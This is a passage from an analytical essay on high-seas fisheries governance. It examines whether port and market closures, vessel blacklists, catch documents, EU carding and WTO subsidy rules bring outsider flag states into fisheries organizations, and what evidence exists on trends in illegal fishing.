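A fourth view is that whether outsiders can land and sell their fish matters more than whether the Agreement binds them. DeSombre (2005), in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience*, argued that trying to persuade non-member flag states to join fisheries organizations had achieved little. The organizations did better once their members began refusing fish without proof that the vessel had followed the rules. Some flag states then joined, others acted to stop their ships from fishing, and ships that kept fishing risked having no buyer.

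The argument depends on how ship registries attract business. Some countries offer a "flag of convenience", registering any foreign vessel for a fee. Regional rules bind a ship only if its flag state has accepted them, so a registry can attract owners by staying out of the organizations. Closures make staying out a drawback, because a low-fee flag is less attractive to owners if it keeps their catch out of Japan or the European Union. DeSombre's workshop presentation, *Trade Restrictions and RFMO Membership*, lists Panama and Honduras as having joined the Atlantic tuna commission in response to its trade sanctions, and Belize and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines as having begun to cooperate with it.

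### How much an outsider has to lose

In the three-state example, a state earns 300 as a member and 400 if it leaves while the other two stay together. Closures must therefore cut its outside profit by at least 100, or 25%, to make staying in as profitable as leaving. In an organization of ten, a member earns only 90, so closures must cut a leaver's profit of 400 by at least 310, or 77.5%.

The outsider's 400 doesn't depend on the number of members, because they act as one player against it. With n equal states and a joint maximum of 900, each member earns 900/n, which gives

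**loss needed = 1 − 9/(4n)**

| States if all join | Profit of each member | Profit of a lone outsider | Loss that closures must cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 400 | 25% |
| 4 | 225 | 400 | 43.75% |
| 5 | 180 | 400 | 55% |
| 10 | 90 | 400 | 77.5% |
| 20 | 45 | 400 | 88.75% |

Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues (2008), in *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*, derived general formulas that give the same profits when all states have equal costs. They also ran 50,000 simulations with randomly drawn, unequal costs. Once there were seven states, the estimated chance that all of them would stay in the organization was zero, however the members shared their gains. The model assumes that nobody can prevent an outsider from fishing. Port and market closures don't prevent it either, but they make it less profitable.

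The percentages in the table apply when the states are equal and share profits equally, only one stays outside, and that state cares only about its income from this stock. They also depend on the remaining members continuing to cooperate, since the prospect of a breakup could by itself deter a state from leaving.

They change again for a newcomer, whose choice depends on what the members offer it. If a fourth state can earn 400 outside and the members offer it an equal share worth 225, closures need to cost it 43.75% of its profit. If the members offer it only 100, the figure rises to 75%. If they offer it nothing, as some organizations effectively do, closures must eliminate all of its profit. Members that refuse to share the catch therefore need much tighter closures than those willing to share it.

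A much smaller percentage fall in the price of fish can cut an outsider's profit by 77.5%. Suppose each boat costs 6 a year to run. With one state outside, there are 400 boats, and each brings in fish worth 8. The outsider's 200 boats earn 1,600 and cost 1,200. If buyers pay it 6.25% less than they pay members, it loses 100, which is enough to make leaving pointless in the three-state case. With ten states, the discount has to be about 19%. Ports would have the same effect by turning away one cargo in sixteen in the three-state case, or nearly one in five with ten states. These figures are for fleets of constant size. If both sides adjust their fleets, the necessary discounts are slightly smaller.

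The result depends heavily on costs. If boats cost almost nothing to run, the discount has to be as large as the loss of profit. But many high-seas fleets have thin margins, and discounts of this size do occur. According to DeSombre, Antarctic toothfish sold within the rules at first fetched double the price of other toothfish, and later up to 40% more. At a 40% premium, fish without papers sells for about 29% less.

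Closures also cost the states that impose them, since ports lose customers and processors lose fish. In the three-state example, the two members earn 200 each with an outsider and 300 each without one, so they would gain from any closure that brought the outsider in and cost them less than 200 a year in total. But closures have their own free-rider problem. Each port would rather other ports refused the outsider, because a port that stays open collects the outsider's fees and still benefits from any recovery in the stock.

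### Why closures need no consent

A state may set conditions for entry to its own ports, or refuse fuel and unloading, as long as it helps ships in distress. It also decides which goods may cross its customs border, subject to its trade agreements. Neither power depends on which treaties the vessel's flag state has signed.

Port and market closures avoid most of the dispute about Articles 8 and 17, even for Peru, the hardest state to bind under the other theories. If a Peruvian trawler catches Greenland halibut in the northwest Atlantic, Canada can keep the fish out of its ports without proving a rule of customary law, as it would have to do to show that Peru had broken the law. Peru can still license the trawler, and the owner can look for another buyer.

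Treaties on closures still need consent, but mostly from the states that close their ports and markets. The treaties require each government to use a power that would otherwise be optional, which is meant to stop ports from competing for outsiders' business.

### What counts as IUU fishing

Most of these tools target "illegal, unreported and unregulated" (IUU) fishing. The definitions come from the FAO's *International Plan of Action* (2001), a voluntary plan that its members approved by consensus:

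- **Illegal** fishing takes place in a state's waters without its permission or against its laws. The term also covers fishing by members' vessels against an organization's binding measures, and any fishing that violates national law or international obligations, including those of cooperating states.
- **Unreported** fishing is fishing that a vessel has failed to report, or has misreported, in breach of national law or an organization's procedures.
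- **Unregulated** fishing includes fishing in an organization's area, against its measures, by stateless vessels or by vessels of non-members or fishing entities. Where no measures apply, it means fishing in a way that is inconsistent with a state's duty under international law to conserve marine life.

The categories overlap. Fishing by the longliner near Fiji, with twice as much tuna in its hold as it recorded in its logbook, is illegal and unreported if the ship flies South Korea's flag. Under Belize's flag, its fishing is unregulated because Belize is outside the commission, and also illegal because Belize has accepted Article 17(2). Under Mexico's flag, its fishing is unregulated, but whether it is also illegal depends on which view of the Agreement is right. Some unregulated fishing may not require any of the plan's measures.

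A port can act against the Mexican boat without settling that question. The plan normally calls for "clear evidence" of IUU fishing before a port refuses a landing, much as Article 23 of the Agreement does, but it suggests a presumption against outsiders. If an organization has identified an outsider's vessel fishing in its area, its members may refuse the catch unless the vessel can establish that it followed the organization's measures.

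The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the party that knows where the fish came from. A master with a hold of frozen tuna and no records can no longer benefit from the lack of evidence. But if the measures give the whole catch to members, an outsider can hardly show that its fishing was consistent with them, and the presumption comes close to banning its fish. Serdy's complaint about newcomers then applies to ports as well as quotas.

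### Vessel blacklists

Fisheries organizations keep lists of vessels they have found engaged in IUU fishing. Members typically refuse to let a listed vessel land or transfer its catch, and they may withhold licences, fuel and other services. The flag state does not have to approve the listing, although the FAO plan calls for fair, transparent and non-discriminatory procedures.

A list has more effect when states outside the organization also use it. The EU's blacklist includes vessels identified by regional organizations, according to the European Commission's *Illegal fishing*. A Lithuanian government page, *List of Vessels Engaged in IUU Fishing*, combines lists from the North Pacific, the South Pacific, the northeast Atlantic and the Antarctic. The Antarctic organization keeps a separate list for non-members. A vessel that breaks the rules off Antarctica can therefore be turned away from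 a Baltic port. The FAO plan also encourages governments to warn banks, insurers and suppliers against dealing with listed vessels, which could affect owners whose vessels avoid strict ports.

The weakness of these closures is that ships can be hard to identify. A list of names is of little use when a ship can change its name 17 times, as the *Asian Warrior* did. A number from the International Maritime Organization (IMO) stays with a ship when it changes name or flag, and the Atlantic tuna commission requires one for most vessels of 20 metres or more. But Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF complain in *Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures* (2026) that the commission is the only tuna organization that does not extend the requirement to all eligible motor vessels down to 12 metres that fish beyond their own country's waters.

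### Documents that travel with the fish

A catch document scheme tracks fish rather than ships. An official certifies where, when and by which vessel the fish was caught, and the certificate goes with the fish when it is landed, sold and exported. Importing states turn away fish without valid papers. States can take part without joining the organization. DeSombre lists China, Mauritius and the Seychelles as cooperating with the Antarctic toothfish scheme, so they accepted one of the organization's controls when they were not members.

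The EU has applied a broader version since January 2010. It allows imports of marine fish only with a catch certificate that the flag state has validated. The EU relies on its own import law, so a flag state that objects to the certificate can refuse to validate it and sell its fish elsewhere.

Validation by the flag state is also the scheme's main weakness, because a government that can't or won't track its fleet can validate false certificates. Paper certificates make this worse because a dishonest exporter can copy one or use it for several shipments. The EU responded with CATCH, a central computer system for checking certificates, which became mandatory for EU importers and authorities on 10 January 2026. The change has not gone smoothly, and in December 2026 the trade body Seafood Europe welcomed an extension with phased deadlines running into 2027, according to Ohlemeier (2026), in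 *Seafood Europe Welcomes CATCH Extension But Warns Structural Issues Remain*.

### The Port State Measures Agreement

The Port State Measures Agreement requires port controls. The FAO's members adopted it in November 2009, and it entered into force in June 2016. China deposited its accession in March 2025 and became the 82nd party when the treaty took effect for it on 16 April. According to the FAO, the treaty had 86 parties by 7 September 2026, when Moldova became the latest country to accede. These parties represent 110 FAO members because the EU counts as one party. Almost three quarters of the world's coastal states have accepted the treaty.

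Each party names the ports that foreign fishing vessels may use. A vessel must ask to enter and provide information about itself, its licence and its catch. The port state checks this information before deciding whether to admit the vessel. If there is sufficient proof of IUU fishing, it must refuse the vessel entry or deny it the use of the port. Inspectors examine some of the vessels that enter and report what they find to the flag state and others. Parties carry out more than 22,000 inspections a year in almost 700 ports.

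The Port State Measures Agreement applies to foreign-flagged vessels, whether or not the flag state has joined. It covers support vessels as well as fishing boats, because an owner could otherwise bring the catch into port on a refrigerated carrier. *China's accession to the port state measures agreement* (Qiyue, 2025) notes that the agreement exempts certain small-scale fishing vessels and container ships.

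China's experience partly supports this view. Chen and Wang (2025), in *China's ratification of the agreement on port state measures*, explain that foreign ports were already inspecting Chinese vessels before China joined. As a non-party, China faced sanctions from the treaty's members but could not use the treaty's dispute procedures. Joining gave it some protection against controls it could not avoid, which is how DeSombre argues closures should work. But Chen and Wang, who work at a marine affairs institute in Beijing, also mention China's reputation, its shift toward higher-value industry and its rivalry with the United States, and they suggest that this rivalry may have been the key to the decision.

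The treaty's largest gap is that vessels can avoid inspection abroad by returning to their own ports. Many distant-water vessels do this, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *China Joins Treaty to Fight Illegal Fishing*. More than 99% of port visits in China are by Chinese vessels. The treaty obliges parties to investigate their own vessels when they suspect wrongdoing, but most parties have concentrated on foreign ones. A government that is lenient with its vessels at sea may also be lenient with them in port.

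Owners can also choose the foreign port with the weakest controls. Chen and Wang warn of "port shopping" where inspections and penalties differ, even within the EU. Telesetsky, in *Laundering Fish in the Global Undercurrents*, describes how "ports of convenience", poorly regulated transfers at sea and offshore shell companies help criminal groups profit from IUU fishing. Each additional party makes the remaining open ports harder to reach, but also increases the business they can gain by staying open.

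### The EU's yellow and red cards

The EU also acts against whole countries. The European Commission first warns a government, a step known as a yellow card. If the government still does not cooperate, the Commission identifies the country as non-cooperating (a red card), and the EU bans imports of its fish. A country can get off the list of non-cooperating countries by showing that it has fixed the problem.

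The EU imposed its first bans in 2014, on Belize, Cambodia and Guinea, as BusinessGreen reported in *EU imposes first ever ban on illegal fishing nations*. By January 2023 the EU had opened 27 procedures, and seven had led to a red card, according to EUbusiness. At the end of 2024, eight countries had yellow cards and five had red cards: Cambodia, Cameroon, Comoros, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago.

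An EU red card deals with the main weakness of catch certificates, which is that they are only as reliable as the government that validates them. When the European Commission gave Cameroon a red card, it said that member states would refuse the country's seafood even if Cameroonian officials had validated the certificate, according to Africanews' *Cameroonian fishery products banned in EU* (2023).

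The cards are also a blunt tool, because the ban covers careful fishermen as well as careless ones. They matter little to a country that sells its fish elsewhere. Cambodia was among the first three countries on the list and was still there a decade later. Comoros acceded to the Agreement in March 2025, after more than seven years on the list. This fits the view that market pressure brings states in, but the delay was long, and Comoros may have had other reasons for joining.

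### Withdrawing subsidies

The newest measure restricts subsidies, which an outsider can receive before it sells any fish. The WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2022) prohibits members from subsidizing a vessel or operator engaged in IUU fishing, as defined in the FAO plan. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fisheries Subsidies Agreement* (2025) notes that very few WTO members had such a rule. The ban begins when the coastal state, the flag state or the relevant fisheries organization makes a final finding of IUU fishing. If an organization has listed the vessel, the ban lasts at least as long as the listing.

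Unlike port and market closures, the subsidy ban needs consent from the state under pressure, because the WTO agreement binds only WTO members that have accepted it. But they don't have to accept the fisheries organization's rules. Suppose a government that has accepted the agreement but is outside the South Pacific organization pays for a trawler's fuel, and that organization blacklists the trawler. Article 3 requires the government to stop the subsidy. Article 11.4 says that nothing in the agreement implies that a non-member is bound by an organization's decisions or recognizes it, "except as otherwise provided", and Article 3 provides otherwise for this one purpose.

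The government could still argue that the organization had broken its own procedures or international law when it listed the trawler. In *WTO's Role in Illegal, Unreported, and Unregulated Fishing Determinations*, Tsai-fang Chen examines how far the WTO would rely on such findings in a dispute. Under the agreement, the WTO doesn't have to decide for itself whether a vessel has fished illegally. This is sensible because trade lawyers are poorly placed to assess a vessel's logbook.

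Two other provisions make it harder to avoid the ban. A subsidy counts as the act of the state that pays it, whatever flag the vessel flies. Members also may not subsidize high-seas fishing in areas where no fisheries organization has competence, so a fleet can't avoid a listing and keep its subsidies by moving to unmanaged waters.

The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies entered into force on 15 September 2025. The Fisheries Subsidies Committee first reviewed members' notifications on 29 October 2026, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). By then 28 members had submitted 78 notifications, of which the committee reviewed 34. Eleven members, including China, had submitted lists of vessels and operators that they themselves had found engaged in IUU fishing. A fund that helps poorer members apply the agreement had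 approved 43 grants worth about $5.1 million.

The WTO fisheries subsidies agreement may not last. Its negotiators failed to agree on a ban on subsidies that create too many boats and too much fishing, which *Could the WTO Save the Oceans* calls the key part. Under Article 12, the agreement ends if members don't adopt comprehensive rules by 15 September 2029, four years after it entered into force, unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. Until then, a government may pay for a fleet that is far too large, as long as no one has found its vessels engaged in IUU fishing and the stocks they fish are not overfished.

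### Whether trade law allows it

The WTO's rules generally forbid members to ban imports or to treat like products from different countries differently. An exporting state can argue that tuna of the same species are like products, whether or not the boat that caught them belonged to a member of a fisheries organization. As DeSombre acknowledges, the WTO has a history of rulings against trade restrictions.

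DeSombre answers that the same rulings show what an acceptable restriction looks like. WTO rules make an exception for measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources, provided that the importing state doesn't discriminate arbitrarily. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that an American ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles was the kind of measure the exception covers, but that the United States had applied it unfairly, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. In 2001, after the United States had changed how it applied the ban, the Appellate Body upheld it. DeSombre also reports that the WTO's secretariat has described the trade measures of the Atlantic tuna and Antarctic commissions as appropriate. The secretariat's opinion doesn't bind a WTO panel, but it makes a challenge look less likely to succeed.

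The FAO plan seems to follow the same logic. Under it, states should use trade measures only in exceptional circumstances, after other measures have failed and after consulting the states concerned, and should avoid acting alone. A catch document that every seller, including members, must provide fits this advice well. So does a blacklist of particular vessels, if their owners have a fair chance to respond.

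The EU's red cards are more open to challenge because the EU decides on them alone and they block fish that nobody has linked to any offence. The EU's best defence is that it warns a government first, negotiates with it and lifts the ban once the government reforms. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on the EU treating similar countries alike.

### Whether small states bear the pressure

The EU's list of red cards gives reason to doubt that port and market closures bring outsiders in. None of the five countries on it at the end of 2024 is a major fishing power. In April 2015 the EU withdrew its yellow card from South Korea, and the Green group in the European Parliament complained that trade policy had outweighed continuing concerns about the country's fleet (Greens/EFA's *Illegal fishing* described South Korea as "let off hook"). The Commission held that South Korea had reformed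 its laws.

On the same day, however, the Commission gave a yellow card to Thailand, one of the world's largest seafood exporters. Many red cards do go to small countries, but owners who want to avoid the rules often register their vessels there, so a system aimed at lax registries would penalize such countries even if the EU applied it fairly. Africanews, for example, describes Cameroon as one of several countries that had recently begun to offer flags of convenience.

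The more serious difference is that a large state may have its own ports, processors and consumers, so it can absorb a closure that would ruin a small exporter. In the ten-state example, the average price of an outsider's fish would have to fall by about 19% to bring the outsider in. If it sells half its catch at home for the full price, the discount abroad has to be about 39%. If it sells everything at home, foreign closures cost it nothing. China's fleet is more exposed than its home landings suggest, because fish that China processes for export to Europe still needs a certificate.

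Large states fear unequal treatment as well. Qiyue warns that some developed countries may single out Chinese vessels for inspection. Common inspection standards and shared reports make such targeting easier to detect but don't rule it out. For small countries, money and access matter more. Cameroon needs staff and equipment to control its register, and a state that has tried to join an organization needs a realistic offer of fish. Without such an offer, port and market closures only protect the existing members' shares.

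### Whether owners simply change flags

When one registry becomes strict, an owner can move a vessel to another. DeSombre concedes that closures are imperfect because there is "always another flag, market". The country that loses the vessel may still face a ban on fish caught by its own fishermen, while the foreign owner whose conduct led to the ban continues fishing elsewhere.

A measure can still apply after a vessel changes flag if it is tied to the vessel itself, the catch or the operator. A blacklist with IMO numbers still identifies a reflagged vessel, and a catch document stays with the fish. The WTO's subsidy ban covers whoever operated the vessel when the offence took place, so selling the vessel doesn't restore that operator's subsidies. The EU's regulation applies to EU operators wherever they fish and whatever flag they use.

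Reaching the operator requires knowing who it is. EJF (2021), a report by the Environmental Justice Foundation, describes how flags of convenience hide the people who ultimately profit from IUU fishing. Governments have no agreed list of such flags. Some registries openly sell their flags to foreigners, while other flag states have company laws so permissive that a foreign-owned fleet may look local. An owner who hides behind a shell company in one country and a flag in another can buy a new ship under a new name if one is blacklisted.

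Bringing a flag state into an organization may also fail to bring its vessels under control. *Flags for Sale*, a statistical study of 38 factors that might attract foreign owners, found that they prefer flags of countries that cooperate little with international efforts to manage shared stocks, whether or not those countries have ratified the main treaties. If closures push such a country to join but its registry carries on as before, the organization still won't control the boats. Importing countries would do better to lift a ban when the flag state can show where its vessels are and what they catch, rather than when it joins.

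## Whether fishing by outsiders has fallen

Illegal fishing has almost certainly fallen in the Southern Ocean, where poachers in the 1990s took several times as much toothfish as licensed boats did. There is less evidence for other regions, and much of it doesn't measure how much outsiders catch.

Suppose Belize does not belong to the western Pacific tuna commission but has a longliner catching tuna there. Belize might join, and the boat might then go on catching the same fish, now as a member's vessel. The owner might scrap the boat, which is the only outcome certain to leave more fish in the water. The owner might also register the boat in Mexico or take it to squid grounds that no organization manages. In each case Belize no longer has an outsider's boat in the fishery, so someone counting members or Belizean vessels could not tell which of these had happened.

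### The Atlantic tuna bans

In 1996 the Atlantic tuna commission recommended that its members stop importing bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose vessels were undermining its limits. The bans on Belize and Honduras took effect in August 1997, and the ban on Panama in January 1998. Panama joined the commission in 1998, Honduras in 2001 and Belize in 2005.

Of the three, Panama best supports DeSombre's argument that losing markets leads outsiders to join, because it joined in the same year the ban against it began. Belize took eight years to join, during which the commission added bans on its swordfish and bigeye tuna. Belize also became a party to the Agreement in 2005, so we cannot tell from its case whether the bans or a new acceptance of the law mattered more.

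These dates show only what governments did. The commission then recommended bans on bigeye tuna from Bolivia in 2002 and from Georgia in 2003. Bolivia has no coast, and its appearance among the tuna-fishing nations is roughly what one would expect if owners were moving their boats out of registries that had begun to cooperate. The bans don't show how many boats moved or stopped fishing.

Bluefin benefited little at first. The commission's scientists estimated that boats caught about 61,000 tonnes in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean in 2007, roughly double the limit of 29,500 tonnes, and members' fleets took most of it. Severe overfishing can therefore continue even after an organization has dealt with fishing by outsiders.

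### Toothfish in the Southern Ocean

Toothfish are the best-documented case because the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) estimated the illegal catch every year until 2010. Its members first heard of unreported catches in 1993. By 1996, poachers had spread from the south Atlantic into the southern Indian Ocean, according to CCAMLR's *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world's first catch document scheme*. CCAMLR estimates that, at its worst in the 1990s, the illegal catch was more than six times what authorized vessels reported.

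| Period | Estimated illegal catch (tonnes) | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996/97 | 32,673 | CCAMLR |
| 2003 | 10,070 | CCAMLR |
| 2004 | 2,622 | CCAMLR |
| 2006/07 | 3,615 | CCAMLR |
| 2016 to 2022, yearly average | under 250 | Licensed toothfish companies |

The estimate for 2006/07 is 89% below the peak. The last row comes from *IUU History*, published by the Coalition of Legal Toothfish Operators (COLTO), a trade body that bases its figures on prices and surveillance. COLTO puts the recent illegal catch at less than 1% of the world's toothfish catch. Its members have an interest in telling buyers that the problem is over, but nothing suggests that poaching on the old scale could now go unnoticed.

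The fall is more impressive because the price of toothfish rose from about $5 a kilogram in the mid-1990s to about $30 today, which made poaching more tempting, at least for anyone who could find a buyer. The peak catch was worth around $160 million a year at the mid-1990s price, and 250 tonnes would be worth $7.5 million at today's price.

#### How good the estimates are

The yearly figures are rough estimates. CCAMLR's *Estimation of IUU Catches of Toothfish Inside the Convention Area* (2010) explains that the secretariat multiplied the time illegal vessels spent fishing by a likely daily catch. It took the fishing time mainly from patrols, inspections and trade documents, and the daily catch from licensed longliners in the same area. For example, if a patrol sighted an illegal vessel and the secretariat assumed 40 days of fishing at 5 tonnes a day, it would add 200 tonnes to the total.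 It usually added nothing for vessels that nobody sighted.

Fewer patrols could therefore produce a lower estimate even if poaching had not fallen. The method also worked better for longlining than for fishing with gillnets (walls of netting that hang in the water), which many poachers later switched to. Partly for this reason, CCAMLR's members asked the secretariat to revise its earlier gillnet figures.

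The wildlife-trade monitoring group TRAFFIC instead compared reported landings with the amount of toothfish in international trade. If more fish are on sale than were reported caught, the difference gives some idea of the illegal catch. TRAFFIC's *Patagonian Toothfish* estimated that the illegal catch in 2000, inside and outside CCAMLR's waters, could be up to four times CCAMLR's figure and might account for half of all trade. TRAFFIC's later totals for 2003 to 2007 were significantly higher than CCAMLR's in every year except 2003.

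That exception matters because CCAMLR's estimate fell by about three quarters between 2003 and 2004. Some of the apparent fall may be due to vessels that patrols stopped seeing or that moved outside CCAMLR's area. Trade figures also contain errors, since customs officers may record a fish under the wrong name or count a re-exported shipment twice. Despite these doubts, the figures are good enough to show a long decline, but not to measure the drop in any one year.

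Local records show the same pattern. In one high-seas division in the Indian Ocean sector, CCAMLR estimated that poachers took more than 1,000 tonnes in each season from 1997/98 to 2000/01, while authorized vessels reported only 156 tonnes there in 1999/2000. Poachers took 7,116 tonnes from the division in all. There was no evidence of illegal fishing there in 2003/04, 2007/08 or 2008/09, but by then there may have been too few fish left to make the trip worthwhile.

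#### What made the catch fall

CCAMLR began listing offending vessels in 1997 and introduced catch documents in 2000. France and Australia arrested 18 vessels around their sub-Antarctic islands between 1997 and 1999. Fishing companies and conservation groups funded ISOFISH, a clearing house that publicized poachers' names, ports and owners.

The order of events doesn't favour any single explanation. COLTO reports that illegal fishing had dropped significantly by 1999/2000, before catch documents could have had much effect and before the Agreement entered into force in December 2001. It rose again after ISOFISH closed, as better-organized operators moved in. In 2003 poachers still took about 10,000 tonnes, although the document scheme was in its fourth year and the Agreement in its second.

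After the estimate fell in 2004, the head of the US fisheries service said the decline was "due in large part" to his agency's import controls, World Fishing reported. This is plausible, since the United States was the third-largest importer. But Australian officials had also chased the *Viarsa 1* for 7,200 kilometres in 2003, in an operation that several governments joined, and this may have deterred other owners. CCAMLR credits all its measures together, which is probably right but doesn't show which ones are worth copying.

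The case is also only partly about outsiders. The *Viarsa 1* flew the flag of Uruguay, a CCAMLR member. The 18 arrests took place around islands where France and Australia have coastal-state powers, so neither country needed the Agreement or a flag state's permission to make them. The illegal catch of 32,673 tonnes includes fish that members' vessels took against their own rules and fish that vessels of any flag took from national waters without a licence.

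Enforcement near the islands pushed vessels out to sea. COLTO writes that between 2005 and 2014 the remaining poachers moved south into international waters, switched to a different species, the Antarctic toothfish, and began using gillnets. For much of that time there were between five and ten of them. In its report for 2009/10, which CCAMLR published, Australia estimated the illegal catch inside the zone around Heard Island and the McDonald Islands at between 0 and 96 tonnes, but its patrols had seen blacklisted vessels working just outside. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing* places the remaining threat on the high seas.

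Governments had to find those last half a dozen ships to stop them. Their operators had nothing to lose, and neither catch documents nor a flag state joining CCAMLR had ended their fishing. In 2014 the environmental group Sea Shepherd began following them with its own ships, and Interpol circulated notices asking police forces for information about them. According to COLTO, all of them have since been arrested or have sunk. CCAMLR records that a multinational operation caught another listed vessel, the *STS-50*, in 2018 with 600 gillnets aboard.

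### What states did after EU warnings

The EU's yellow and red cards offer more cases than the tuna bans, and several of the countries it warned later joined the Agreement.

| Country | EU warning | Joined the Agreement | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | June 2014 | September 2014 | 3 months |
| Vietnam | October 2017 | December 2018 | 14 months |
| Thailand | April 2015 | April 2017 | 2 years |
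| Comoros | October 2015 | March 2025 | over 9 years |
| Togo | November 2012 | 2022 or early 2023 | about 10 years |

The three Southeast Asian countries export a lot of seafood and joined fairly soon after their EU warnings, which fits the view that market pressure leads countries to join. The Philippines may have joined too soon for the warning to be the cause, since it had signed the Agreement in 1996 and a government can rarely start and complete a ratification in three months. Togo joined about eight years after the EU lifted its warning, when it had long been free of that pressure.

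Joining the Agreement also did not satisfy the EU. The United Nations' *Sixteenth round of Informal Consultations of States Parties* (2023) lists Cambodia among the parties attending in March 2023, yet Cambodia still had a red card at the end of 2024. Belize, Guinea, and Trinidad and Tobago had each been parties for years when they received red cards, so joining evidently hadn't led them to control their fleets to the EU's satisfaction.

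Some reforms have not lasted. The European Commission cleared Panama in October 2014 and warned it again in December 2019. It warned Ghana in 2013, cleared it in 2015 and warned it again in 2021. The Commission judges a country mainly on its laws, inspectors and monitoring equipment, and a government can put all of these in place, then let its efforts lapse once its exports are safe.

Another difficulty is that many of the EU's yellow and red cards had little to do with outsiders. Sri Lanka, which lost access to the EU market in 2015 and regained it in 2016, already belonged to the Indian Ocean tuna organization whose rules its boats had broken. In Thailand's case, the EU complained largely that the government barely monitored its fleet.

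Thailand shows that all the possible outcomes can occur in one fleet. When Indonesia and Papua New Guinea tightened control of their waters, some Thai trawlers left for the Saya de Malha bank, a remote shallow area in the Indian Ocean, where Greenpeace found them in 2016. Thailand then called vessels home for inspection, and in 2017 it joined both the Agreement and the southern Indian Ocean's fisheries organization. A table of carded states would list this as a success, but whether the bank's fish benefited depends on how many trawlers returned there after inspection.

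### Global estimates

In 2009, David Agnew and co-authors published the first worldwide estimate of illegal and unreported fishing. They used surveillance records, trade data, stock assessments and expert judgement to estimate the illegal share of the catch in each fishery they studied, covering 54 countries' waters and the high seas. They then scaled the results up to the rest of the world's catch and estimated a total of 11 to 26 million tonnes a year in the early 2000s, worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion.

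Reported marine catches were then about 80 million tonnes a year, so the hidden catch would have been between 12% and 25% of the total marine catch, including the hidden part. The claim that one fish in five is illegal probably comes from this estimate. allAfrica (2026) repeated it in June 2026 as an estimate for fish consumed today, although the underlying data are more than twenty years old.

Agnew's estimate was offered as a baseline for judging later efforts, but it did not measure fishing by outsiders. The high seas supply only 10–15% of the world's wild catch, according to Agostini (2026). The FAO puts that wild catch at nearly 92 million tonnes in 2024, as reported in Carbon Brief's *Mombasa*, which makes the reported high-seas catch roughly 9 to 14 million tonnes. Vessels there are unlikely to hide twice as much as they report, so most of Agnew's upper figure must come from national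 waters, where a coastal state can send its own patrols without relying on Article 17.

Nobody has repeated Agnew's estimate in a way that would show a trend. Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 8 to 14 million tonnes of unreported catch may enter illicit trade each year. That is less than Agnew's range, but the two estimates measure different things by different methods, so the difference between them is not evidence of a decline. Sumaila's team also put the resulting economic loss at $26 billion to $50 billion a year. The top of that range matches the "up to $50 billion" in ABC News' *15 countries in Kenya adopt the Mombasa declaration to fight illegal fishing* (2026), which attributes the figure only to experts.

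The FAO has published guidance for estimating IUU fishing one fishery or region at a time. This seems better than a single global estimate, which combines fishing by an unlicensed Senegalese canoe, a Spanish trawler that under-reports its cod and a stateless longliner. Such an estimate could fall by half even if fishing by outsiders doubled.

Agostini's figures show total high-seas catches rising from 1950 to 2006 and then staying fairly stable. The total could have stayed stable while outsiders caught less and members caught more, or the reverse.

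### What satellites can see

Most large fishing vessels carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position so that other ships can avoid them. Satellites pick up these signals, and since about 2012 researchers have used them to track individual vessels.

Jaeyoon Park and co-authors (2023) combined a decade of these signals with public vessel registers to reconstruct the identities of about 35,000 fishing and support vessels, including their changes of name and flag. A ship that changes flag can keep a single record if its hull and radio history match. Park and co-authors found that vessels that were internationally unregulated or lacked a public authorization did close to 20% of high-seas fishing. The southwest Atlantic and the western Indian Ocean were the main hot spots.

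That 20% is the closest thing to a worldwide measure of the problem, but it is at best an upper bound. A vessel without a public authorization may have one that its government doesn't publish. A vessel fishing a stock that no organization manages is unregulated, but it isn't an outsider in the Agreement's sense because its flag state has no organization to join. The study also gives a single figure for the whole decade, so it can't show whether fishing by outsiders fell over that time.

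Changes of flag are easier to track than the reasons for them. An owner may reflag to escape a blacklist, qualify for a coastal state's licence or pay less tax. A ship's flag is also a poor guide to who runs it. *The Prospects of the High Seas Treaty* (Scott and Liu, 2025) describes the *Hai Feng 718*, a refrigerated carrier registered in Panama but managed by a Beijing company and owned by a Chinese state enterprise.

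#### Squid and the unmanaged high seas

Katherine Seto and co-authors (2023) produced the clearest evidence about vessels moving to unregulated areas. They studied boats that attract squid with lamps bright enough to be seen from space at night, even when the boats' transponders are off. Between 2017 and 2020, the fleet's fishing effort grew from 149,000 to 251,000 vessel-days a year, an increase of 68%. About 86% of the effort took place in areas where squid fishing was unregulated.

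Most of the boats worked in more than one ocean region. Fishing effort stayed level in areas where management was increasing and rose in areas with none. Seto and co-authors suggest that operators may be taking advantage of the gaps. The pattern also fits a fleet that follows the squid, whose numbers vary widely from year to year, and four years is a short time to tell the two explanations apart.

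If the explanation is right, it raises a problem for every view of the Agreement. A Chinese squid boat outside Argentina's waters breaks no limit set by a fisheries organization, because no such organization manages squid in the southwest Atlantic. Perfect enforcement of Article 17(2) would not affect that boat, and might increase the number of boats there by making other grounds harder to enter. As governments prepared in August 2026 to meet in Rome, the Pew Charitable Trusts' *At Rome Meeting, Countries Should Focus on Gaps in High Seas Fisheries* (2026) asked them to address such gaps in management.

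Fishing can also shift from one member's fleet to another's. The European Parliament (2026) asserts that when an EU vessel leaves a ground managed by a fisheries organization, a non-EU vessel replaces it, usually with lower environmental and social standards. It offers no measurements, and the replacement could well be a member's boat with a legitimate quota. But when owners sell a vessel abroad because a strict government has tightened its rules, the sale does not reduce total fishing.

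#### Boats that satellites miss

Tracking studies miss boats that don't broadcast their positions. Heather Welch and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vessels hid up to 6% of fishing activity by switching off their transponders, apparently on purpose. A 2024 study in *Nature* compared radar images with public signals and found that roughly 75% of industrial fishing did not appear in public tracking systems, according to Global Fishing Watch's *In Mombasa, Africa Can Launch a New Era in Ocean Governance*.

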